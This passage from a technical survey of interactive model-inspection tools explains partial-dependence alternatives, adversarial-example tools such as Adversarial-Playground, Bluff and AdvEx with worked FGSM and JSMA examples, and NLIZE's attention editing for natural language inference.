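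Accumulated local effects, which Apley and Zhu described in 2020, deal with the problem by making only small edits. The program divides the feature's range into narrow intervals. Within each interval it takes only the people whose recorded values fall there, moves each of them to the lower end and then to the upper end, and averages the difference in score. It then adds up these average differences from left to right:

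effect up to interval m = Σ over k from 1 to m of (1/n_k) Σ [pred(x_i with f = z_k) − pred(x_i with f = z_(k−1))].

Interval k runs from z_(k−1) to z_k, and the inner sum covers the n_k people in that interval. With a few hundred people in the data, the interval from 175 to 180 cm would contain adults but no four-year-olds, so the calculation would never include the absurd score of 0.9.

This method requires the user to choose the width of the intervals. Wide intervals make the edits large again, while narrow ones leave only a few people in each average and make the curve jumpy. The curve also still shows an average, so if patients of both kinds in the falls example take every dose, their rises and falls cancel within each interval and the curve is as flat as before. Accumulated local effects therefore complement individual curves rather than replace them. *Measuring Variable Importance via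 Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) uses the approach to compute how important each feature is, with much less computation than several popular methods.

### Letting the program choose the curves

Prospector's users choose which patients and features to inspect, and with thousands of patients and hundreds of features, they can easily miss something. Several later tools search for interesting curves automatically, and some of them build directly on Prospector.

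Britton's VINE finds groups of people whom the model treats differently. It computes the individual curves for a feature and clusters them by slope, so curves with similar shapes are grouped together even if one is higher than the other. Comparing heights instead produced groups that a person would recognise as wrong. For each cluster, VINE finds the single yes-or-no question that best separates its members from everyone else, such as "is it a working day?". Finally, it merges clusters with nearly identical descriptions. The chart shows the overall average as a black line and each cluster as a coloured one, and clicking on a cluster shows its individual curves.

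Britton tried this on a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 17,379 records. The partial dependence plot for hour of the day peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE separated out weekends and holidays, when rentals rise steadily without those sharp peaks. VINE should do equally well in the falls example, since the two groups have opposite slopes and one question about blood pressure separates them.

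An early version of VINE also found a group of spring days between July and December with unusually low predicted rentals. Such days are impossible, and they appeared because the plots had moved spring days into December, much as the table above gave a four-year-old a height of 180 cm. Britton presents this as a useful discovery, because a data scientist could respond by dropping one of the two overlapping features. But a cluster with a clear description can consist entirely of impossible cases, so the user still has to check whether the description makes sense.

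To compare VINE with older charts, Britton measured how well an algorithm could reproduce the model's predictions using only the charts. For each case, the algorithm looked up every feature's contribution in its chart, added the contributions to the average prediction, and compared the total with the model's actual output. VINE's charts did better than partial dependence plots on all three datasets, and better than individual curves on two of them. Individual curves did far better on the third, which covered 442 diabetes patients. Britton calls this measure an "information ceiling", because a person would rarely read the charts so exactly. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how much of the information in the charts a user would absorb.

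*Automated Dependence Plots* (Inouye, Leqi and colleagues, 2019) selects interesting plots automatically and allows several features to change at once. A plot could then show predictions as age and height increase together, which would avoid at least some of the children with implausible heights for their age.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2025) built PDPilot, the most recent of these tools, for Jupyter notebooks, the documents in which many data scientists write and run their code. Bertini also worked with Krause and Perer on the 2016 paper about the glucose example. PDPilot shows a grid of plots, ranks them, and lets the user filter them by feature type and curve shape. It clusters individual curves, as VINE does, and is a black-box tool like Prospector. According to its documentation, it needs a table of data, the correct answer for each row, and a function that returns the model's predictions.

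PDPilot helps users see which data points are in a cluster. In an example with house prices, the user selects a group of curves in the plot for basement area. PDPilot then highlights the same houses in green in all the other plots and shows small histograms comparing them with the full dataset. The user might notice that the highlighted houses are mostly old and form a hypothesis about why basement area affects their predicted prices differently. VINE would describe the group with a single question, which is quicker to read but can miss a pattern that involves several features.

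Kerrigan and colleagues evaluated the tool by studying how seven machine learning practitioners used its ranking, filtering and clustering to analyse a model. A study of this size can show how people work with the tool and where they get stuck, but it is too small to measure precisely whether they understand a model better than they would with a plain list of plots.

Plots of this kind are now common in general software for data science, and the What-If Tool includes them as well.

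### Why a lower score need not mean a lower risk

The label on a patient's glucose bar marks a value that would lower the risk predicted by the model. A patient could reach that value and, for any of several reasons, be no better off. The label can still look like medical advice, and Krause and colleagues themselves speak of finding "actionable insights" in a model.

Britton recounts the best-known example, which comes from research on pneumonia. A model trained on hospital data predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors treated these patients aggressively, which improved their outcomes. The low score may accurately forecast what happens to asthmatic patients under the usual care. In a tool like Prospector, switching a patient's asthma from "no" to "yes" would therefore lower the predicted risk, but this does not mean that developing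 asthma would protect the patient. A hospital that used the score to decide who could wait would harm asthmatic patients by taking away the treatment that had produced their good outcomes.

Some features are only records of an illness. The example patient in Perer's slides has seven diabetes diagnoses on file. Dragging that number to zero would probably lower the predicted risk a great deal, but deleting the diagnoses would not cure the patient. Age does affect many diseases, but suggesting a lower age is useless because patients can't change it.

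Even when a feature does cause the disease, changing it in real life usually changes other things too. A patient who loses weight through exercise may also lower their blood pressure and glucose. Prospector changes only the BMI value in the record, so it may understate how much the exercise would reduce the risk. If the patient loses weight because of an undiagnosed cancer, the same drop in BMI comes with quite different changes, and Prospector's predicted risk is too low.

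*Causal dependence plots*, by Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, addresses the part of the problem caused by these knock-on effects. When the user changes one feature, the method also changes the features that depend on it. For instance, it might lower blood pressure by a certain amount for every kilogram lost. This requires a causal model of how the features influence one another, and nobody has a reliable one for much of a medical record. The output also still comes from the predictive model, so if that model has learned that asthma protects people, a more accurate account of how asthma affects other features will not correct that error.

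Researchers need evidence about patients, ideally from a randomised trial, to find out whether lowering a patient's glucose lowers the risk of disease. The program's suggested changes are more useful for testing the model. If it suggests that a patient acquire asthma or move to exactly the average glucose value, the data scientist has probably found a fault.

The gap is smaller when the score itself determines what happens to someone. If a bank uses a cutoff score to decide who gets a loan, it will accept an applicant whose score rises above the cutoff, whatever their true chance of repaying. Knowing which change would raise the score is therefore useful to the applicant, as long as they can make that change and it doesn't alter another feature in a way that lowers the score again.

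## Adversarial-Playground: letting an algorithm choose the change

Prospector suggests changes to one feature at a time. A digit image has hundreds of pixels, and someone editing them by hand will rarely find a small combination of changes that makes a network misread the digit. Norton and Qi's *Adversarial-Playground* (2017) presents a web tool that uses an algorithm to find such a combination. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it.

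The tool attacks a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the digits that Harley also used. The user picks an attack and a starting image, sets the attack's strength with a slider and, for some attacks, chooses which wrong digit the network should report. Clicking "Generate Adversarial Sample" runs the attack. The page then shows the original and altered images side by side, each above a bar chart of its ten prediction scores. In one example, a "6" becomes a "5". Norton's code page lists 11 default starting images, one for each digit plus a "9" that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

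### Two definitions of the smallest change

Norton and Qi write the network as a function f that returns a label for an image. A targeted attack starts from an image x and a chosen wrong label y_t, and looks for

x' = arg min over s of { ‖x − s‖ : f(s) = y_t }.

In words, it looks for the image closest to x among all the images s that the network labels y_t. An untargeted attack accepts any change of label:

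x' = arg min over s of { ‖x − s‖ : f(s) ≠ f(x) }.

The smallest untargeted change is never larger than the smallest targeted one, because any image that gets the target label also gets a label different from the original. The second formula refers to the network's original answer, which may be wrong. For the misclassified "9", the nearest image with a different label might be one that the network classifies correctly.

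The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L⁰ norm counts the pixels that differ, the L² norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the L^∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel of a 784-pixel image by 1 gives a size of 1 under all three norms. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives 784 under L⁰, 2.8 under L² and 0.1 under L^∞. An attack that keeps L⁰ small therefore leaves a few strong specks, while one that keeps L^∞ small can spread a faint pattern over the whole image.

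### The fast gradient sign method

The tool's untargeted attack uses the L^∞ norm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x' = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output for image x gets further from the correct label y, and θ stands for the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas the attack keeps them fixed and changes the image to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and the sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative. The attack then brightens or darkens each pixel by ε in a single step.

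A toy calculation shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a score with the same curve as the diabetes classifier. An image with a sum of 2 scores 0.88. If every pixel has room to move, each can be changed by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the sum. Each change lowers the sum by only 0.005, but together the 784 changes lower it by 3.92, to −1.92, and the score falls to 0.13.

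Random noise is a poor way to find these failures because most of its changes cancel. If a coin toss decided the direction of each pixel's change, the sum would typically shift by about 0.14, and the score would stay near 0.88.

For a classifier like this one, FGSM finds the most damaging change that the limit ε allows. A deep network's response is curved, so FGSM's single straight step only approximates the most damaging change. Even so, with ε at 0.25, one MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. A change of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits.

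FGSM doesn't solve the minimisation problem above. Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that it was built for speed rather than to find the smallest perturbation. It uses all of ε even if a tenth would have been enough. Users of the tool can get closer to the minimum by lowering the slider and generating new images until the network's answer changes back.

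### The saliency-map attack

The targeted attack changes few pixels but may change them a lot, so it uses the L⁰ norm. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues developed the method in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), and Norton and Qi call it the Jacobian Saliency Map Approach (JSMA). The Jacobian is a table of how quickly each of the ten outputs changes as each pixel changes.

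The algorithm uses this table to choose which two pixels to alter. It considers only pairs that would, if altered, raise the target digit's output and lower the sum of the other nine outputs. Among those, it picks the pair with the largest product of the two effects. Here is an invented example with three pixels.

| Pixels altered | Effect on target | Effect on other nine | Product of rise and fall |
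|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5 | 0.20 |
| a and c | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | −0.1 + 0.1 = 0 | not eligible |
| b and c | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3 | 0.09 |

The algorithm alters a and b, recomputes the table for the new image, and repeats. It stops when the network classifies the image as the target digit or when the number of altered pixels reaches a limit. Choosing pixels in pairs gives it more options. Pixel c would be ineligible on its own because altering it raises the other outputs, but pairing it with b offsets the increase.

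In 97.1% of attempts, Papernot and colleagues made the network classify a digit as the target they had chosen, by changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784.

Both attacks need the network's gradients, so Adversarial-Playground isn't a black-box tool, even though it displays only inputs and outputs.

### How the need for speed shaped the tool

TensorFlow Playground, which inspired the tool, runs entirely in the browser. Norton and Qi judged that this would be too slow for attacks on larger networks, so they put the computation on a server with a graphics processor. In their prototype, the server also drew the images, saved them as files and sent them to the user, and each request took 4,821 milliseconds on average. They then changed the server to send only the 784 pixel values and ten scores, and the browser drew the images. This cut the delay by about 30%, to 3,335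 milliseconds, which is still far too long for the picture to respond while the user moves the slider. That is presumably why the tool has a button.

Adversarial-Playground also speeds up JSMA. For an image with M pixels, the original algorithm compares on the order of M² pairs at every step. The faster version first ranks the pixels by their effect on the target digit, then considers only pairs whose first pixel is among the top k, which reduces the search to the order of M·k pairs. In the three-pixel example with k = 1, the faster version would check only the two pairs that contain a and still find the best one.

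Norton and Qi tested both versions on 10,000 digits. These are the results when the attack could alter at most 15% of the pixels.

| Version | Share of attacks that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Original JSMA | 0.824 | 0.745 s |
| Faster, k = 10% of pixels | 0.777 | 0.468 s |
| Faster, k = 15% | 0.816 | 0.473 s |
| Faster, k = 20% | 0.833 | 0.466 s |
| Faster, k = 30% | 0.844 | 0.464 s |

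With k at 15%, the new version succeeds almost as often and is about 1.6 times as fast. The full results cover four different limits, and the largest speedup among them is about 1.7 times, less than the twofold speedup claimed in the abstract.

The number of pairs searched falls far more than the running time. With 784 pixels, the original compares 613,872 ordered pairs per step, and the version with k at 15% compares about 92,000. Doubling k from 15% to 30% makes almost no difference to the time. Norton and Qi suspect that, for images this small, most of the time is spent on something other than searching for pairs. Some of the gain may also come from the programming, since they compared their own code with an existing library's. In an earlier version of the paper, they mentioned that rewriting their code with lower-level functions had made it much faster. If k stays at 15% of the pixels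 as images grow, it is no longer a "small constant", and the search still grows with M².

Drawing in the browser probably matters more to users than the new attack algorithm. Browser drawing saves about 1.5 seconds, while the new algorithm saves about 0.3 seconds if the test timings carry over.

Speed also limited what the tool could show. Norton and Qi chose MNIST partly because larger colour images take longer to attack, and they left out Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks because those are much slower. They suggested computing the slow attacks in advance, which would mean offering a fixed set of attack strengths.

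### What the side-by-side images can show

A successful attack proves that a failure exists close to a particular image. The user can also check whether the altered image still looks like the original digit, which the algorithm doesn't do. If so many pixels have changed that a "6" now looks like a "5", the network's answer of "5" is reasonable.

An unsuccessful attack proves much less than a successful one. The original JSMA failed in 17.6% of cases at the 15% limit, but a better algorithm might have succeeded on the same images. The interface's 11 starting images are also too few for users to estimate how often attacks succeed. The rates in the table come from a separate test on 10,000 digits outside the interface.

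The tool also doesn't explain why the network fails, because its bar charts only show that the scores changed. Norton and Qi say that it helps non-experts understand why, but they measured response times and success rates and did not report a user study.

### Bluff: following an attack through the network

Das, Park and colleagues (2020) built *Bluff* to look inside a network for the reasons an attack works. The network is InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The attack is projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a limit, here measured with the L² norm. The user picks an original class and a target class, such as giant panda and armadillo, and sees which units respond to the attacked images. Bluff summarises hundreds of images per class, and the team did the heavy computation beforehand on a machine with eight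 graphics processors.

For each image, Bluff records each unit's highest activation anywhere in the picture, then takes the median over all images in a group. It keeps the units with the highest medians in each layer and colours them. Green units matter only for the original class, blue only for the target class, orange for both, and red only for attacked images. Lines between units show how strongly one feeds the next. Hovering over a unit shows image patches that activate it, so the user can guess what it detects.

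In the panda example, the attack activates a unit that seems to detect small brown birds. That unit feeds others that respond to scales and bumps, which armadillos have. When the attack turns diamondback snakes into vine snakes, it activates units for the colour blue, although vine snakes are green.

Bluff can also compare two strengths of attack. For the snakes, the weaker attack activated 28 red units and the stronger one 9. Two other pairs of classes showed the same pattern (42 units versus 16, and 29 versus 8). Das and colleagues concluded that weak attacks work by combining many unrelated features, which they called "death by a thousand cuts".

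Another possible explanation is that the weak attack's group may consist of the images that were easiest to flip, since Bluff includes only images on which the attack succeeded. Running both strengths on the same images would separate the two effects. High activation also doesn't prove that a unit caused the error, as with the bright nodes on Harley's canvas. Das and colleagues planned to let users delete a unit and watch the prediction, which would test this directly. They also planned user studies, but had only informal feedback when they published.

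### AdvEx: attacking a whole dataset

*Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) criticised both tools for showing only one network and a narrow view of the attack. It also warned that the visible specks on MNIST digits could give learners a false sense of security, because attacks on colour photographs are often invisible.

Their own tool, AdvEx, attacks all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each image is a dot in a scatterplot, with the left half coloured by true class and the right half by predicted class. When the user raises the attack strength and starts the attack, dots move and change colour, and a bar shows how far accuracy has fallen. A second network, such as one trained to resist attacks, appears alongside for comparison. AdvEx can thus show how often an attack succeeds on a dataset, which Adversarial-Playground can't. Users can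 also click on a dot to see the image, the added noise and the scores. Besides FGSM, AdvEx demonstrates a black-box attack called ZOO, which estimates the gradient by making tiny changes to the input and measuring the effect on the scores.

You et al. tested AdvEx with 12 people who knew some machine learning but little about attacks. They excluded two who had done badly on basic questions. The other ten spent an average of 16 minutes with the tool, and their scores on questions about attacks rose from 50% to 93%. With all 12 included, scores rose from 52% to 90%. Scores on the basic questions, which covered material AdvEx doesn't teach, hardly changed, so the improvement probably isn't just from practice with the quiz.

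The study had no comparison group. You et al. argued that no existing tool offered a fair comparison and that AdvEx is meant to supplement ordinary teaching. But AdvEx includes a tutorial and explanatory text, and a group that read only the text would have shown how much the interaction added. Seven experts who tried the tool also liked it, though one found it hard to tell which images the network had misclassified before the attack began.

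### Image classifiers in 2026

The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images as well as ordinary ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on randomly altered images left the error rate between 86% and 90%.

Researchers now use much harder tests. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 186 defended models under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The limits in this table are L^∞ limits, so 8/255 means each colour value can change by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

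| Dataset | Limit | Best ordinary model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model still gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack, and it is less accurate than the best ordinary model without an attack. The leaderboard Bunzel used has no models newer than 2024, so there may be better ones.

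A network that resists small changes to its input doesn't necessarily classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, took four robust ImageNet classifiers and generated 1,008 images to which two of them confidently gave different labels. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices on its own set of images between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matched each choice. One classifier could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did.

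The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not involved in making the images. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

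## NLIZE: changing words, attention and predictions in a language model

*NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for probing language models. Users can change the input words, some of the model's internal values, and its answer. The effects of changing words are harder to interpret than those of changing pixels. An attack on a digit image can brighten a pixel very slightly, but no change to a word is that small. Replacing a word can alter the meaning of the whole sentence, so if the model's answer changes, the new answer may be either correct or a mistake.

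Liu and colleagues designed NLIZE over about seven months of weekly meetings with two researchers in natural language processing. Researchers in this field already probed their models by hand. They would start with a simple example, replace a word or phrase, run a script to see whether the prediction changed, and print internal values to look for the cause. NLIZE lets them do all of this on one screen.

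### Natural language inference

The model in NLIZE performs natural language inference. It receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" means that the two conflict, and "neutral" means that neither applies. Liu and colleagues illustrate the task with the premise "A boy ate an apple."

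| Hypothesis | Correct label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A kid ate fruit. | entailment | A boy is a kid and an apple is a fruit. |
| A boy ate a banana. | contradiction | He ate an apple instead. |
| Tom ate an apple. | neutral | The boy may or may not be Tom. |
| A boy ate a Fuji apple. | neutral | It could be another kind of apple. |

The banana example assumes that both sentences describe the same event, since otherwise the boy could eat an apple and then a banana. The order of the sentences also matters. If "A kid ate fruit" is the premise, then "A boy ate an apple" is neutral, because the kid could be a girl and the fruit could be a pear.

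The examples in NLIZE come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), its creators gave online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each of the three labels. Other people checked some of the pairs, and *Probing the Natural Language Inference Task with Automated Reasoning Tools* (2020) reports that at least three out of five raters agreed on the label for 98% of these. As many as two of the five could still have disagreed, so some of the "correct" labels are debatable.

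### Encoder, attention and classifier

NLIZE examines a model that Parikh, Täckström and colleagues introduced in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016). The model's basic version got 86.3% of the SNLI test pairs right, equalling the best earlier result with about a ninth as many trained weights. Liu and colleagues divide the model into three stages, which many language models of the time shared.

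The encoder turns each word into a vector, here a list of 200 numbers. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors.

The next stage computes attention, the weights that set how much the network draws on each word of one sentence when it processes a word of the other. For premise word i and hypothesis word j, with vectors a_i and b_j, the network computes a score

e_ij = F(a_i) · F(b_j),

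where F is a small network and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Softmax, the formula that turned a digit network's sums into probabilities, then turns the scores for each premise word into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the premise word is "apple" and the hypothesis is "Tom ate an apple".

| Hypothesis word | Score | e^score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
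| Tom | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| ate | 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| an | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| apple | 3 | 20.1 | 0.81 |

These scores are invented, but most of the weight usually does go to the matching word. The network uses the weights to average the hypothesis words' vectors, so the result is mostly the vector for "apple". It averages the premise words' vectors in the same way for each hypothesis word. Researchers call a strong weight between two words an alignment.

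The classifier compares each word's vector with the average vector aligned to it. It adds up the results for each sentence and turns the two totals into three prediction scores.

The basic version of the model does not use word order. Parikh and colleagues give the example of "A band playing with fans watching" and "A band watches the fans play". Human annotators labelled the pair a contradiction, but the model predicted entailment.

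### Replacing words and measuring stability

NLIZE can perturb a sentence automatically by replacing nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a standard database of English words and their meanings. It changes only one word in each pair of premise and hypothesis, so when the model's answer changes, the user knows which word was responsible. Users can also type their own sentences.

The tool then plots the model's answers in a triangle, with one corner for each label. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the corners and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the prediction scores for their labels, the point is at

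p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + p₃C₃.

For example, if neutral is at (0, 0), contradiction at (1, 0) and entailment at (0.5, 0.87), then scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 in that order put the point at (0.45, 0.61), fairly close to the entailment corner. Three equal scores would put it in the centre. The plot loses no information because the scores add up to 1, so any two of them determine the third. A large yellow circle marks the original pair and small grey ones mark the variants, so the user can quickly see whether they form a tight cluster.

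Liu and colleagues summarise the result as stability, the share of perturbed variants that keep the original predicted label. They warn that stability is unreliable when a pair has fewer than ten variants. With only five, a single changed label lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

Stability also depends on where the original point lies. A pair with scores of 0.48 for entailment and 0.46 for neutral can change label after a tiny shift, while another pair's entailment score could drop from 0.95 to 0.60 without affecting its stability. Many of the least stable pairs were close to a boundary between two labels, but some moved a long way when one word changed.

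To help users find such cases, NLIZE shows how stable the model's predictions are for about 10,000 SNLI pairs held out from training. The user picks a combination of correct and predicted labels, such as neutral pairs that the model labeled as entailment. A histogram shows how stable those predictions are, and the user can go from a bar to individual sentences.

### Why entailment is less stable

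Among the pairs that the model got right, entailment predictions were much less stable than neutral or contradiction ones. Parikh and colleagues had found that their basic model was more accurate on entailment (91.3%) than on neutral pairs (83.6%) or contradictions (85.8%), so the instability may not reflect a weakness in how the model handles entailment.

Liu and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from the task. Entailment holds only if the hypothesis is no more specific than the premise, and synonyms are rarely exact. In "A kid ate fruit", replacing "kid" with a near-synonym such as "toddler" makes the hypothesis neutral, since the boy in the premise could be ten years old. The contradiction and neutral labels are less sensitive to such changes. "A boy ate a banana" remains a contradiction if "boy" becomes "lad", and "Tom ate an apple" remains neutral if "ate" becomes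 "devoured".

Suppose that a person checked all 100 variants of an entailment pair and got these results.

| Correct answer for the variant | Model keeps "entailment" | Model changes its label |
|---|---|---|
| Still entailment | 70 | 5 |
| No longer entailment | 10 | 15 |

The stability is 0.8, but only 5 of the 20 changed labels are clear errors, because the other 15 variants needed a new label. The model also kept its label on 10 variants where it should have changed it, and these errors count as successes in the stability score. A model with a stability of 1 would keep every label and get 25 of these variants wrong.

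Someone has to read the variants to find their correct labels, and some variants barely make sense. WordNet defines synonyms broadly, and Liu and colleagues found that it often produced obscure words or odd usages. Their tool could not check whether a variant was valid English.

*Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a companion Python library that adds another method. It translates a sentence into several other languages and back into English, which often produces a more natural paraphrase. However, several words may change at once, so the user no longer knows which one affected the answer. Later tools offer many more ways to generate altered text.

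### "Pile" and "heap"

In one of the pairs that moved a long way, the premise describes a very young child in a red coat and a pink hat who makes a snowball "in a large pile of snow". The hypothesis is the same sentence without "very young", so this is an easy case of entailment. But when NLIZE replaced "pile" in the hypothesis with "heap", the prediction changed to neutral.

NLIZE shows the model's attention both as lines between words in the two sentences and as a matrix with a cell for each pair of words. It can also show how each cell has changed since the previous run, so users don't have to remember the old values as they do with Harley's digit canvas. In this example, the display showed that the model had not aligned "pile" with "heap", which could explain the error.

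To test an explanation like this, the user clicks a cell of the matrix and uses a slider to change its weight. The tool rescales the other weights in the row so that they all still add up to 1, then computes a new prediction. When an expert aligned "pile" with "heap", the prediction moved from neutral only as far as the boundary with entailment.

The missing alignment was therefore only part of the problem. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model's vectors for the two words are too different. This fits how the classifier works. In the original pair, it compares "pile" with "pile", so the vectors are the same. After the edit, it compares "pile" with something close to "heap", and if those vectors differ too much, even a perfect alignment will look like a mismatch.

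The model can also predict the correct label when its alignment is poor. For "A couple is taking a break from bicycling" and "sisters sit next to their bikes", it aligned the unrelated words "take" and "next" but still correctly predicted neutral.

### "Green jacket" and "green tea"

An attention edit did correct the label for another pair. The premise is "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea" and the hypothesis is "A woman is drinking green tea". The tea could be black, so the correct label is neutral, but the model predicted entailment. It had aligned the two occurrences of "green". When the expert set the attention weight between them to zero, the prediction changed to neutral.

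NLIZE also displays each sentence's grammar as a tree, which shows that one "green" describes the jacket and the other describes the tea. Liu and colleagues concluded that models might benefit from using grammar when they align words.

The basic version of the model ignores word order, so it has to give the same label to any two premises that contain the same words. The premise "A woman in a jacket is drinking green tea" contains exactly the same words as the original premise, but it does entail the hypothesis. The model will therefore get one of the two wrong, however it is trained. This is stronger evidence than one corrected label that the model needs some information about which words belong together.

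The edit is weaker evidence that the alignment of the two greens caused the error. Suppose the premise's "green" gave a weight of 0.8 to "green", 0.1 to "tea" and 0.1 to all the other words together. Once the first weight is set to zero, rescaling multiplies the others by five, so "tea" now has 0.5. The new label could come from removing one alignment or from strengthening another. Breaking any strong alignment might also make the model more likely to predict neutral, because it leaves a word without a match. A user could check this by removing the alignment between the two occurrences of "woman". If that edit also produced neutral, the effect would not be specific to the alignment between the greens.

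### Reassigning a wrong label

NLIZE also lets users work backwards from a chosen prediction. They drag the circle in the triangle to the label they want, and the program looks for a small change to the model's weights that would produce that label. Ordinary probing tools, by contrast, leave the trained model as it is.

The program looks for new weights W' that minimise

C·J(W') + ||W' − W₀||².

J is the loss, which is small when the model gives the pair its new label, and W₀ stands for the original weights. The second term is the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. C sets how much the new label matters compared with keeping the weights close to their original values.

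If an invented model has a single weight w that starts at 1, and the loss is (w − 3)², the best value of w is (3C + 1)/(C + 1). The weight moves only to 1.18 if C is 0.1, to 2 if C is 1, and to 2.8 if C is 9, which is close to the value of 3 that would fit the new label perfectly. Without the second term, which penalizes changes to the weight, the program could change the model drastically to fit this one pair.

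The user can allow or block changes in each of the three stages, which gives seven settings that allow changes in at least one stage. Liu and colleagues tried all seven on a sentence pair that the model had labelled entailment when the correct answer was neutral. Six settings moved the prediction almost all the way to neutral. The setting that allowed changes only in the attention stage failed.

The experts tentatively suggested that the attention stage combines the meanings of words, while the encoder and classifier can create new meanings. The formulas partly support this, because changing the attention stage only changes how the model averages the vectors it already has.

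But the result comes from a single pair. The classifier could correct this answer by raising the neutral score for every pair, without improving how the model processes the two sentences. The penalty on large changes doesn't rule this out. Running the updated model on the other 10,000 or so pairs would show how many answers the repair had changed from right to wrong.

The failure also doesn't conflict with the green tea example, which involves a different pair of sentences. A user editing by hand can set one weight to any value for one pair of sentences, but an update to the attention stage has to change F, which computes the weights for every pair of words.

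### What nine people thought of it

The two language researchers had helped design NLIZE, so Liu and colleagues sought opinions from other people. They first demonstrated the tool to four visualisation researchers: three PhD-level students and one postdoc. The four had trouble telling the types of prediction apart and recognising the correct label, and they wanted legends on the plots. Liu and colleagues fixed these problems before the next round.

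After a demonstration, five PhD-level students in language processing each used the tool for 30 minutes. They often typed two similar sentences, looked at the attention and the prediction, and changed some words or negated the hypothesis. One student found a sentence pair with a wrong alignment but a correct label, and another pair with both wrong. Forcing the correct alignment on the second pair didn't help.

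All the participants found the tool convenient for trying out hypotheses. One wanted to examine several similar examples at once. Those who didn't work on natural language inference found the many displays hard to follow at first. In the companion paper, Liu and colleagues mention a test with five students that also lasted 30 minutes. Some of the students said that people without a deep understanding of the model might need more guidance.

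These sessions were a reasonable way to find faults in the interface. They had no comparison group and no test of whether the students' explanations were right, so they can't show that people understand a model better with NLIZE than with their own scripts.

The companion library also supports a task in which a model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph. When the user deleted "partial" from one question, the question's meaning changed, and the model gave a different answer that was also correct. Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2020) later built *XplaiNLI*, another interactive tool for natural language inference, which runs several methods on a sentence pair and explains each method's decision.

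### Does attention explain a prediction?

Displays like the ones in NLIZE were common by 2018, and people often took a high attention weight to mean that a word was responsible for the answer. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this assumption on several tasks, including SNLI. Most of the models tested were recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word in both directions.

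They first compared attention with other measures of how much each word matters, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted. For SNLI, the average agreement was between 0.43 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

Next, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also used an algorithm to search for very different weights that gave nearly the same output, and often found them. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". The new weights highlighted "was" instead, and the prediction score remained 0.01. They argued that displaying the original weights would be misleading, because "waste" and "was" can't both be mainly responsible for the score.

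A likely cause is that a recurrent network mixes information between words before it computes attention. The vector at "was" may already encode that the review calls the film a waste of time, so it doesn't matter much which of the two vectors gets the weight.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the network had learned to compute its attention together with everything else, so weights inserted by hand are not a fair alternative. They also objected that attention can be one explanation without being the only possible one. They trained new networks to give the same answers with different attention, rather than altering the weights for one example at a time.

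Such networks did exist, although their attention usually differed less than Jain and Wallace's results had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the new attention weights were as informative as the original ones by giving each set to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, this network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, was 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the new ones. The scores were 0.753 and 0.503 on hospital notes about diabetes, and almost the same on notes about anaemia. In most cases, then, the original weights contained useful information about which words matter.

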